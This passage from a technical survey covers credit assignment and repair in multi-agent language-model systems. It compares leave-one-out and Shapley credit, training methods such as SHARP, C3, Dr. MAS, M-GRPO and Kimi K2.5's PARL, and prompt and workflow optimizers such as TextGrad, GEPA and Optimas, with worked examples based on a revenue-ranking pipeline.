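*D*ᵢ = *R*(whole team) − *R*(team with agent *i* replaced by a default).

The second term does not depend on what the agent did, so any change in its behavior that raises its difference reward raises the team's reward by the same amount. When the default is to do nothing, people also call the difference reward leave-one-out credit.

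The Shapley value averages an agent's contribution over smaller teams as well. Let *v*(*T*) be the chance of success of a team *T*, and let *n* be the number of agents. The value for agent *i* is

φᵢ = Σ (|*T*|! (*n* − |*T*| − 1)! / *n*!) × (*v*(*T* with *i*) − *v*(*T*)),

where the sum covers every team *T* that does not include *i*. Equivalently, let the agents join one at a time, note how much each one adds, and average over every possible order.

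Suppose a searcher S, a coder C and a checker K work on programming tasks, with these chances of success:

| Team | S | C | K | S, C | S, K | C, K | S, C, K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The three agents can join in six orders:

| Order | S adds | C adds | K adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, C, K | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| S, K, C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
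| C, S, K | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C, K, S | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| K, S, C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| K, C, S | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.283 | 0.483 | 0.133 |
| Leave-one-out credit | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The Shapley values add up to 0.9, the success rate of the full team. Leave-one-out credit counts only the orders in which an agent joins last. It adds up to 1.4, because some successes need two or three agents and each gets full credit.

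Leave-one-out credit is the right measure for deciding whether to keep the checker. If a success is worth €10, the checker adds €3 per run to the current team. Its Shapley value would put the gain at only €1.33, which might lead someone to drop a checker that costs €2. The Shapley value is better for dividing a fixed total, such as a payment for the finished work. Adding up either kind of credit does not give the effect of removing two agents. Removing both S and K lowers the success rate by 0.6, but their leave-one-out credits add up to 0.7 and their Shapley values to 0.417.

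Leave-one-out credit and the Shapley value also differ when agents duplicate each other's work. If two searchers find the same decisive fact, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero leave-one-out credit. Training on that credit would not reinforce either one's search, although the team needs one of them. The Shapley value splits the credit equally between them.

However, the exact calculation soon becomes impossible as the number of agents grows. Three agents form 8 possible teams (counting the empty one), ten form 1,024, and a hundred form about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Leave-one-out credit for a hundred agents needs only a hundred comparisons.

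### What takes the missing agent's place

An agent's credit depends on what replaces it:

| Replacement | Question answered |
|---|---|
| An empty message | Was this message better than none? |
| A cheap default, such as one simple search | Did the agent earn its extra cost? |
| Another reply from the same agent | Was this reply better than its usual ones? |
| The orchestrator doing the subtask itself | Was delegating worthwhile? |

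In the failed Cedar run, comparing the retriever's reply with an empty message gives a misleading result. Without the retriever's $644m, the orchestrator has no figure for Cedar and probably still fails, so the retriever's credit is 0 − 0 = 0, the same as an idle agent's. But if a second attempt by the retriever would lead to success half the time, comparing its reply with a fresh one gives 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

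### SHARP: hiding a sub-agent's result

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a training method named after Shapley values. The paper calls the full Shapley calculation intractable and uses leave-one-out credit instead. After each run, the system hides one sub-agent's result, has the orchestrator answer again, and subtracts the new score from the original to get that sub-agent's credit. Each sub-agent's reward is 0.9 times the team's score, plus 0.9 times its own credit, plus 0.1 times the share of its tool calls that were valid. In a successful run, a sub-agent that made no difference gets 0.9 before the tool bonus, and one the team needed to succeed gets 1.8.

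The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to play both the orchestrator and the sub-agents on 5,975 MuSiQue questions that require combining several facts. SHARP averaged 32.56 over four benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for MATPO, the best method that shares one reward among all agents. The 14.05% gain in the abstract is relative to the average of four multi-agent systems, one of them untrained. The relative gain over MATPO alone is 5.7%.

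Most of that gain came from MuSiQue, where accuracy rose from 47.00% to 50.76%. With only 200 test questions, that is seven or eight more correct answers. Accuracy rose to 47.60% when only the orchestrator received individual credit, and to 48.00% when only the sub-agents did. The time per training batch nearly doubled, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, although the trained system used about 9% fewer tokens per question.

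After training, 12.96% of sub-agent calls were useful, meaning the answer was right with the call and wrong without it. Another 4.40% were harmful. The remaining 83% made no difference to the result, but they weren't necessarily wasted, because no sub-agent can get positive credit in a run that fails, and sub-agents that find the same fact each get zero.

One problem with hiding a sub-agent's result is that the orchestrator may notice. In one of the paper's examples, the orchestrator was asked what percentage of the world's Jews were Ashkenazi in 1931. It answered 92% with its sub-agent's findings and 85% when they were hidden, but in the second case it noted in its reasoning that "the tool's response was masked". It was reacting to the masking, which would not occur in an ordinary run without a sub-agent.

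Another example shows that an error in the final score also makes the credit wrong. The question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The sub-agent correctly reported that formal parties did not exist yet, and the orchestrator answered accordingly. Without that report, the orchestrator linked the governor, Thomas Jefferson, to the later Democratic-Republicans. The paper classes the sub-agent as harmful, so the grader must have accepted the Democratic-Republican answer and rejected the correct one.

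Li and colleagues also assign credit by removing an agent, in a simpler system where one agent thinks about a mathematics problem and another solves it. The method often improved results, but the gains varied across models and datasets.

### C3: replacing a single message

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Trace Is the State* that removing an agent changes what later agents read, which introduces an error that more runs cannot correct. The error is the same for every message the agent might have written at that point, so it does not affect which message looks best, but it can distort comparisons between agents.

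Their method, C3, replaces the message instead. It restores the run to the point just before a message, samples several alternatives from the same agent, and lets the rest of the team finish several times from each. The credit for alternative *j* is

*A*ⱼ = mean reward after *j* − mean reward after the other alternatives.

Suppose C3 tests four instructions that the orchestrator might send to Cedar's retriever, with four continuations each. The results are invented:

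| Instruction | Successes | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Find Cedar's revenue for 1 January to 31 December 2025 | 4 of 4 | +0.67 |
| Find Cedar's revenue for calendar 2025 | 3 of 4 | +0.33 |
| Find Cedar's 2025 revenue | 1 of 4 | −0.33 |
| Find Cedar's latest annual revenue | 0 of 4 | −0.67 |

C3 thus penalizes the orchestrator for a vague instruction. When it then assigns credit to the retriever, it compares only replies to the same instruction, so the retriever isn't penalized for the wording.

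These estimates are rough. With *n* alternatives and *B* continuations in total, the variance of each credit is σ²*n*²/(*B*(*n* − 1)), where σ² is the variance of the reward after a given message. For four alternatives, 16 continuations and success rates near 50%, the standard error is 0.29. The first and last instructions clearly differ, but a credit of +0.33 could easily be due to chance.

In a two-agent system, where one agent planned a solution to a mathematics problem and the other wrote it out, C3 ranked alternative messages much better than a critic, a model trained to predict their value. Its ranking from four continuations had a correlation of 0.69 with a separate ranking from 16. The critic's had a correlation of 0.29, and more training data did not close the gap. Chen and colleagues then used three methods to train Qwen3-4B in the same two roles:

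| Method | Source of credit | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | CMATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | A critic | 69.3% | 3.3% | 95.3% | 92.9% |
| MAGRPO | One score for the whole run | 74.5% | 5.3% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| C3 | Continued runs | 82.8% | 8.0% | 96.3% | 93.4% |

The large gain on MATH500 held across five training runs, but those runs limited responses to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and one training run per method, C3 raised the average score on four benchmarks by 2.26 points over the starting model, and MAPPO raised it by 1.17 points. C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO because it regenerates only the messages after the one it tests.

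Longer workflows are a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues split the continuations into two halves and measured how closely the two halves agreed in ranking the alternatives for the first message, with a correlation of 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Workflow | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|
| Chain of 2 agents | 0.64 |
| Workflow of 4 turns | 0.46 |
| Planner, 2 parallel solvers and an integrator | 0.28 |
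| Chain of 3 agents | 0.16 |
| Chain of 5 agents | 0.15 |
| Chain of 10 agents | 0.01 |

The formula for the noise does not include the number of agents, as the paper emphasizes, but the first message affected the outcome far less in the ten-agent chain than in the two-agent chain, so even moderate noise hid its effect. Based on the variances in the paper, a correlation of 0.5 would take roughly 65 continuations of each alternative in each half for the ten-agent chain, compared with one or two for the two-agent chain.

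These tests used only text, so the trace contained everything the later agents needed. A team that uses live websites or databases has to restore those too, as in any counterfactual replay.

### Dr. MAS: a separate average for each agent

When GRPO is applied to a team of agents, it subtracts the average reward of the whole group of runs, even when an agent was active in only some of them. This is part of the trouble with using GRPO in a team, and it is a simpler problem than working out which agent contributed what.

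Suppose seven of eight runs succeed. The search agent writes four messages, one in a successful run and three in the failed one. The group's mean reward is 0.875 and its standard deviation is 0.33, so the first message gets an advantage of +0.38 and the other three get −2.65 each. On average, training strongly discourages the search agent's messages. But the failed run may have needed extra searches because it was already going badly.

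Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, instead use the mean and standard deviation of the rewards over each agent's own messages. Here they are 0.25 and 0.43, so the successful message gets +1.73 and the others −0.58. Feng and colleagues also show that, under the shared average, the typical squared size of an agent's training updates grows with the factor

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²)/σ²,

where μₖ and σₖ describe agent *k*'s messages and μ and σ the whole group. In the example this factor is 5.3, while separate averages make it 1.

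They tested this on a team with a verifier that decides whether to search, a search agent and an answer agent. The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of questions:

| Model | One model or three | GRPO | Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | One shared by all agents | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | One for each agent | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | One shared by all agents | 41.5 | 42.5 |
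| Qwen2.5-7B | One for each agent | 28.0 | 43.8 |

With GRPO, the last team stopped calling the search agent. This failure accounts for most of the 15.2% relative gain in the abstract, since the other three rows average about 5%. A single agent trained with GRPO scored 42.1, only slightly below the repaired team. In the same setting, using only each agent's own standard deviation gave 42.9 and using only its own mean gave 39.1, which suggests the scale of the updates was the main problem.

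Separate averages do not stop free-riding, because every agent in a run still receives the same reward. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that Dr. MAS does not solve credit assignment across agents and turns.

### M-GRPO: separate groups and separate rewards

Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, go further with M-GRPO, which gives the orchestrator and the sub-agent different rewards as well as separate groups. The sub-agent's reward is

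0.1 × valid format + 0.4 × correct final answer + 0.5 × a language model's rating of the subtask,

or zero if the format is invalid. Suppose the rating is either 0 or 1. A good search in a failed run then earns 0.6, while an idle sub-agent in a successful run earns only 0.5. Hong and colleagues chose the weights so that a sub-agent would not suffer too much from other agents' failures, or learn to please the rater without helping the team.

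Since the orchestrator may call the sub-agent twice in one run and ten times in another, M-GRPO duplicates or drops calls at random until each run has eight. It then compares all 64 calls from eight runs of the same task. These calls respond to different instructions, so a sub-agent given a hard or badly worded subtask still looks worse than one given an easy subtask.

In tests with Qwen3-30B-A3B on three web-research benchmarks, training both agents did better than training only the orchestrator. On the training questions, a single trained agent did worst. Hong and colleagues plot these results as curves but give no table of scores, so the size of the gains is hard to judge.

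### The decision to delegate

All these methods assume a fixed set of sub-agents, but the orchestrator decides which ones to create. Gao and colleagues define an agent swarm partly by the orchestrator's ability to create sub-agents during the run, with roles, models and tools that depend on the task. A role may then appear in only one run of a group, so Dr. MAS has no other runs to average it with. There is also no fixed list of agents to assign Shapley values to.

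Credit for a sub-agent's result also differs from credit for the decision to create the sub-agent. Hiding the result shows what the orchestrator does without it after planning around the sub-agent and waiting for it to finish. If the orchestrator had never delegated, it might have done the search itself.

Past runs can make a good decision look bad. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, with these success rates:

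| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 90% | 30% |
| Delegating | 80% | 50% |

The best policy is to delegate only the hard tasks. If the orchestrator always does this, its success rate will be 50% with delegation and 90% without. Delegation will look 40 points worse, although it raises success on the hard tasks by 20 points.

The records contain no hard task that the orchestrator did alone, just as the pop-up log contained no pop-up without a click, so sorting the records by difficulty does not help. According to Zhang's survey of credit assignment, an effect can be learned from past runs only if the orchestrator sometimes took each option in the same situation and its choice did not depend on anything unrecorded that also affects success.

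Developers can meet both conditions by having the orchestrator occasionally choose at random, or by restoring a run to just before the decision and trying both options. Measuring the 20-point gain with a standard error of 5 points would take about 184 continuations of each option. GRPO makes a rough version of this comparison when some runs in a group delegate and others do not. If all eight runs make the same choice, the group provides no evidence about whether delegating is better than not delegating.

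SHARP simply gives the orchestrator a bonus based on the average positive credit of its sub-agents. This encourages the orchestrator to create sub-agents that help with the task. But the formula treats a harmful sub-agent the same as a useless one, and an orchestrator that answers correctly without sub-agents gets no bonus. *Cognitive Kernel-Pro* (2025) describes a way to credit individual steps of the orchestrator. It normalizes the feedback on each subgoal separately from the feedback on the whole task, then combines them, so that neither dominates.

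### How Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), gives the most detailed public account of how a company trained a large-scale orchestrator. The method, Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL), uses the reward

*r* = λ₁*r*(parallel) + λ₂*r*(finish) + *r*(performance).

The last term scores the final result. The first rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, to prevent what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself. An orchestrator that never delegates produces no evidence that delegation could help, so this reward encourages experimentation.

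By itself, that reward would encourage the orchestrator to create many sub-agents with nothing useful to do. The second term therefore rewards the share of subtasks that sub-agents complete. An orchestrator could still earn both rewards by assigning trivial subtasks, so Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, until only the final result is rewarded.

Moonshot also limits how long a run may take, measured in critical steps:

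Σₜ (*M*ₜ + maxᵢ *S*ᵢₜ),

where *M*ₜ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage *t*, usually one, and *S*ᵢₜ is the number that sub-agent *i* takes. If three retrievers need 4, 6 and 9 steps, the stage costs 1 + 9 = 10. Splitting the longest job into 5 and 4 steps lowers the cost to 7. The training tasks include broad searches and large collections of documents that one agent would struggle to finish within the limit. The prompts never tell the orchestrator to work in parallel.

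Moonshot trains only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and training treats their replies like the output of any other tool. Moonshot gives two reasons for this, unstable training and ambiguous credit. Credit is ambiguous because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show which sub-agents did well.

Freezing the sub-agents avoids the question of how to divide credit among them, but leaves their mistakes uncorrected. The retriever will never learn to check the column heading, although the orchestrator can learn to write "calendar year". In Hong and colleagues' experiments, training both agents worked better than freezing the sub-agent, though their system was much smaller. Freezing also does not settle which of the orchestrator's own decisions deserves the credit.

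On broad searches, the swarm raised K2.5's F1 score from 72.8% to 79.0% and ran up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. This comparison measures the swarm's overall effect, but not how much each part of the reward contributed to it. Later tests give mixed evidence on whether PARL training led to too much delegation. K2.5 ran the most sub-agents in SwarmBench without saving the most time. The later Kimi K3 seldom delegated needlessly in *MS-EVAL*, but Moonshot may have trained it differently.

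Other companies had disclosed less by May 2026, when Zhang completed a survey of orchestration traces. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both run agents in parallel, and Anthropic had described how 16 Claude agents built a C compiler together. But neither company had said publicly whether it used reinforcement learning to train this coordination.

### From three agents to three hundred

Academic experiments are much smaller than the systems companies run. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), for example, trains a 4-billion-parameter orchestrator on 3,742 mathematics questions. The orchestrator can call tools and three larger models.

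| System | What receives separate credit | Size |
|---|---|---|
| C3 | Single messages | 2 agents in training, up to 10 in other tests |
| Dr. MAS | None; each agent has its own average | 3 agents |
| M-GRPO | Sub-agent calls | About 8 calls per run |
| *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* | The orchestrator | Up to 12 rounds of 4 parallel calls |
| Kimi K2.5 | The orchestrator | Up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps |

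K2.6 is larger still, with up to 300 sub-agents. Zhang also found that, of 84 works in the survey's collection, 23 assigned rewards or credit to agents, 8 to orchestrators and 2 to messages. None trained an orchestrator to decide when to stop.

Extra runs take a lot of compute with 100 sub-agents. If C3 tried four alternatives to each sub-agent's reply and continued the run four times from each alternative, it would need 1,600 continuations for a single run. The average sub-agent's effect would also be hard to measure, because Shapley values add up to the team's success rate and so can average at most 0.01 across 100 sub-agents. Measuring an effect of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.005 takes about 20,000 continuations with the sub-agent and 20,000 without it. Some sub-agents matter far more than average, and those are easier to find.

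Developers can shorten training by testing only some of the sub-agents. In SHARP, calculating credit for a random fraction of sub-agents made training faster but reduced the gain in accuracy. A judge model could choose which sub-agents to test, as in PROVER. Developers could also hide the results of ten sub-agents at a time and examine a group more closely only if the answer changes, although this would miss sub-agents whose work was duplicated by a sub-agent in another group.

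Freezing the sub-agents most reduces the number of decisions that need credit. In Moonshot's test on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, Kimi K2.5 had at most 15 steps as the orchestrator, while each sub-agent had up to 100. If training runs are similar, PARL has to assign credit to about 15 decisions per run instead of 1,500.

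## Revising prompts and workflows from diagnosed failures

Many developers cannot train the models they use because they access them through a provider's API. They can still change the prompts, the tools, the tests and the way the orchestrator divides the work, so they need to work out from a failed run which of these to edit and how.

### Passing criticism back through the graph

*TextGrad* (2024) adapted backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each part of a neural network should change. A person or a model criticizes the final result, and the system works backwards through the dependency graph. At each output, a language model reads the comments collected so far and comments on each input used to produce that output. These inputs include prompts, which a model then rewrites based on the comments.

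If the criticism is that Cedar should rank first, a good pass through the failed run might look like this:

| Output | Comment on the output | Change to the component's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| W: answer | Cedar should rank first | None; the writer reported the rates it received |
| G: growth rates | Cedar's 2.7% is too low | Compare the dates before dividing |
| C3: Cedar in euros | €566.7m covers the wrong months | None; the currency tool has no prompt |
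| R3: Cedar's revenue | $644m is for the year to June 2025 | Copy the dates from the column heading; if they don't match, look for half-year reports |
| Orchestrator's instruction | "2025 revenue" is ambiguous | Always give start and end dates |

The growth rates also depend on Alder's and Birch's figures, and the right comment on those is that nothing needs to change. A model that has to comment on every input may suggest a change anyway, and a wrong comment at one node makes every comment further back less reliable. *TextualVerifier* (2025) points out that TextGrad does not check its own feedback. Adding a check that splits the reasoning into steps and takes a majority vote raised accuracy from 68.2% to 70.4%.

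Two later systems try to keep each component's feedback separate. *TextResNet* (2026) separates feedback about what a component should have done from complaints about its inputs, and uses only the first kind to rewrite the component's prompt. *CEPO* (2026) instructs the model rewriting an agent's prompt to consider only what that agent received and produced. This restriction makes sense because Cedar's retriever, for example, cannot follow advice that depends on Alder's dates, which it does not see.

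*Trace is the Next AutoDiff* (Cheng, 2024) presents an alternative called Trace. Its optimizer uses the execution trace and feedback on the result to revise prompts, settings or code.

### GEPA: keeping several good prompts

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also has a model read whole traces, but it keeps many versions of the prompts. In each round, GEPA picks a version of the system and one component to revise, then runs that version on a few tasks. A model reads the traces, the scores and any explanations, such as compiler errors, and rewrites the component's prompt. If the new version scores higher on the same tasks, GEPA keeps it and tests it on a larger validation set.

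The way GEPA picks the version to revise matters a great deal. Here are three invented prompts for a revenue retriever, with 1 for success:

| Prompt | Company with a calendar financial year | Filing with fiscal and calendar totals | Company with only fiscal and half-year figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: find the annual revenue | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B: check the column heading | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C: add up the half-years | 0 | 0 | 1 |

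GEPA drops A because B is at least as good on every task and better on one. It then picks B two thirds of the time and C one third, in proportion to the number of tasks on which each is best. Always revising the prompt with the best average would ignore C, the only one that works for the last company. On four benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, while always revising the best version raised it by 6.1.

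The next table gives average scores on six benchmarks. MIPROv2 is an optimizer that can also add worked examples to prompts.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO (changes the model's weights) | 48.9 | not tested |
| Trace | not tested | 56.3 |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | not tested | 59.1 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| GEPA with merging | 52.4 | 66.4 |

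GEPA used about 3,900 runs per benchmark on average, compared with 24,000 for GRPO. But GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, and made the model slightly worse at following instructions, so better-tuned GRPO training might have narrowed the gap. GRPO scored higher than GEPA on competition mathematics, 38% to 32%.

Merging takes prompts for different components from different versions and combines them. It helped GPT-4.1 mini, but on the instruction-following benchmark it cut Qwen3-8B's score from 38.6% to 28.2%, below the 36.9% the model scored with the original prompts. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the drop to the timing of the merges and the share of runs spent on them.

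GEPA cycles through the components without diagnosing which one needs work, so in the revenue pipeline it would spend as many rounds on the writer as on Cedar's retriever.

### Optimas: a local reward for each component

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, train a model to score each component's output by how much it helps the whole system. To collect training data, they run the system up to a component, sample two outputs, and continue several times from each. The output with the higher average final score is the preferred one. If *y*⁺ is the preferred output, *y*⁻ the other and *x* the input, the reward model *r* learns by minimizing

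−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)),

where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. This is like C3's comparison of alternative messages, except that the trained model can then score new outputs without further continuations.

Optimas picks a component at random and looks for a prompt, setting or model that raises its local reward. It accepts the change only if the whole system improves on a small validation set. Since any change can alter what counts as a good output from other components, Optimas then updates the reward models with new comparisons.

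| Task | Original system | TextGrad | DSPy | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 21.2 | 20.9 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions | 57.5 | 57.0 | 60.3 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical search | 40.7 | 41.3 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| Questions needing several documents | 33.8 | 24.9 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Programming | 36.7 | 35.7 | 33.8 | 38.9 |

DSPy is a framework for optimizing prompts. Each method used a similar number of runs. The gain in product recommendation is smaller than the original system's variation between runs, but three of the other gains are large.

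The reward models chose the better of two outputs 78.0% of the time. GPT-4o, given 20 examples, did so 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. Methods that rely on a model's opinion of each component may therefore be unreliable, although newer models may do better. The local rewards also reflect quirks of the final score. On questions needing several documents, the reward model scored short answers higher because the benchmark's F1 score penalizes extra words.

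Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, Optimas reaches a point where no change to a single component would help. The system may still have faults at that point. If separate components fetched Cedar's two fiscal-year figures, Optimas would reject a correction to either one alone, because the errors in the two figures cancel.

### Changing the workflow

Better prompts cannot supply a missing tool or check. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowRight, which trains the agent that designs the workflow together with the agents that help build it or carry it out. Each role's credit is the negative of the fraction of its own nodes that caused a failure. In the Cedar run, for one faulty agent node, an orchestrator that designed all seven nodes could receive −1/7, and a model that ran the five agent nodes could receive −1/5. The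 calculation needs only the trace, but its accuracy depends on identifying the faulty node correctly.

With Qwen3.5-4B, average accuracy rose from 32.1% to 34.9% when only the workflow designer learned and to 37.1% when several roles learned. Under GRPO, the credit for faulty nodes contributed 0.7 points of the designer's gain, and rewarding valid contributions added 2.1 points.

Some of FlowRight's improvements require no training. Guidance drawn from its own past runs added 0.9 points. Guidance with one worked example lowered its score below the starting point, while five examples added as much as 2.6 points. Letting the system create missing tools, skills or agents added 4.8 points over a fixed set, more than any other design choice in the study. Reusing components from successful runs added another 1.4 points, but only 0.5 when the system also learned from failed runs.

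*MULTILOOP* (2026) also found that changing only the prompts was not enough. In a search system, prompt changes led the orchestrator to create few sub-agents and give them long searches. The share of searches that hit the 30-step limit rose from 19% to 46%. An optimizer that could also change the system's structure improved the system.

Prompts and workflows are best revised together. *Joint Workflow and Prompt Optimization for User Behavior Simulation* (2026) explains that the right change to an agent's prompt depends on what happens upstream, so it compares four workflows in every round of prompt revision. If the orchestrator starts sending exact dates, for example, Cedar's retriever no longer needs a rule for interpreting "2025".

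### Giving the correction back to the agent

A diagnosis can also help the agent retry the failed task. *AgentDebug* presents a system that checks each step for errors, identifies the one that caused the failure, and tells the agent how to correct it. The researchers built a test set of 200 annotated failures from household tasks, online shopping and general research. The system was 17% more accurate than the best alternative at finding the step that caused the failure, and its feedback raised task success by a relative 26%. The project's code repository, ulab-uiuc's *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*, lists this gain as "up to" 26%.

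Zhu, Ye and colleagues' follow-up, *AgentDebugX*, is an open-source toolkit that makes this a loop. It detects a failure, looks for the cause, turns the diagnosis into a correction and runs the task again. This feedback can help a failed task succeed, but a developer who wants to change a prompt permanently needs to know whether the change helps with other tasks.

### Testing a repair across many tasks

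Revision starts with collecting failures and grouping them by cause. *ProbeAgent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that omits a CSV file in one task and a JSON file in another. Both omissions may be the same mistake, finishing the computation without delivering the output. But a file can also be missing because the write failed, which needs a different fix.

Developers next trace each group of failures to the step that caused it, using replay where possible because even strong models often identify the wrong step. They then decide what to edit, which may not be the component that produced the wrong output. For example, a retriever can work properly and still return an outdated policy because a rule elsewhere selected the wrong document.

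In *DAAF*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to make this choice from a list of prepared edits, such as replacing a support manual or turning off parallel tool calls. The model can also leave the system unchanged or report that it cannot decide. On 114 telecom support tasks, 83 of which had failed, the chosen edits fixed 52 of the failures and made one of the 31 successful tasks fail.

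Developers should normally change one component at a time, so they know which change made the difference. In the DAAF study, however, only 11.4% of the edits had any effect alone, compared with 31.0% when combined with others. If a well-supported correction changes nothing, it may work only with another correction. In the version of the Cedar run with a wrong period and an old exchange rate, neither correction works without the other.

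The developers then test the change on tasks that nobody used to write it. Suppose the old system succeeds on 150 of 200 such tasks. They run it again without changes, run the new version once, and get these invented results:

| Result in the original run | Tasks | Old version succeeds again | New version succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 50 | 15 | 28 |
| Success | 150 | 135 | 138 |
| Total | 200 | 150 | 166 |

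The new version seems to rescue 28 failures, but 15 would have recovered anyway. It also seems to break 12 successes, but the old version failed 15 of those tasks on its second run. The actual gain is 16 tasks, or 8 percentage points. If the new version won on 36 tasks and lost on 20 compared with the re-run, the standard error is

√(36 + 20 − 16²/200)/200 = 0.037,

or 3.7 points, so 200 tasks are barely enough to detect this improvement.

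*Simplicity is Enough* (2026) describes an optimizer that starts by reading the traces of up to 15 of the worst-scoring cases. These cases are useful for diagnosis, but testing a revision on any tasks selected for their poor results can overstate its benefit, because some of them scored badly by chance and would improve without any change.

The test should also use the model that will run the new prompt. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) measured the effect of having a different model choose between repairs to single actions. On household tasks, Qwen2.5-7B's success improved 25 points less with repairs chosen by running the larger Qwen2.5-14B than with repairs chosen by running the 7B model itself. Choosing from twenty trial runs per repair with the 14B model worked no better than choosing from two with the 7B model. When a further-trained version of the 7B model made the choice,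 the loss was 55 to 60 points. Prompts may be less sensitive to the choice of model than single actions are, but repeating the tests after a model update would be prudent.

### How repairs go wrong

A repair based on a mistaken attribution can leave the original fault in place and introduce another. Suppose a diagnosis blames the growth agent for the Cedar error, and a developer tells that agent to estimate calendar-year revenue from fiscal-year figures. The ranking may come out right, but the retriever still returns figures for the wrong period to anything else that uses its output. If someone later fixes the retriever, the growth agent may adjust a figure that is already correct. Running each subtask's acceptance tests after a repair, as well as checking the final answer, would reveal the retriever's fault.

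A prompt can also overfit the few cases that produced it. A rule that Cedar's financial year ends in June helps only with Cedar. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) reports that GEPA expanded a prompt for command-line tasks from 5 lines to 103, adding lessons for particular tasks. The success rate rose from 62.5% to 70.8% on the tasks GEPA had used, but on a larger set that included new tasks it was 54.5%, below the original agent's 56.8%.

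The percentages are consistent with 22 tasks attempted twice each, so the drop below the original agent may come from a single attempt. The task-specific lessons are stronger evidence of overfitting. The best method in the comparison, which reached 72.7% on the larger set, rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already do. That method is a product of the company where all three researchers work.

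A separate set of validation tasks can catch overfitting during the search. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an optimizer's subject-specific additions improved results on training tasks but worsened them on validation tasks, so the optimizer spent the rest of the run removing them.

Even a sound rule can do harm where it doesn't apply. *HarnessX* (2026) attributes 7% of the failures in one set of household tasks to added rules that helped with some tasks but made the agent skip valid actions or stop searching too soon in others. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps lessons out of the prompt until the system detects the kind of failure they address. For example, a retriever would get the advice about half-year reports only after its figure failed the period test.

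Finally, improving one component can break the next. Suppose Cedar's retriever learns to return two correct half-year figures for 2025, $334m and $356m, but the currency tool reads only the first. Cedar's revenue then appears to fall by 46.8%, a much worse error than the original.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to catch such conflicts before running anything in *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference*. Their system, FlowFixer, uses a model to write conditions for every node, including the inputs it needs and what must happen before it. FlowFixer rejects edits that violate these conditions and tests the rest by running the workflow. It repaired 71.3% of failures from three commercial workflow platforms. A condition that the currency tool must receive one amount covering the whole year would have blocked the half-year change until someone added a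 step to sum the two figures.
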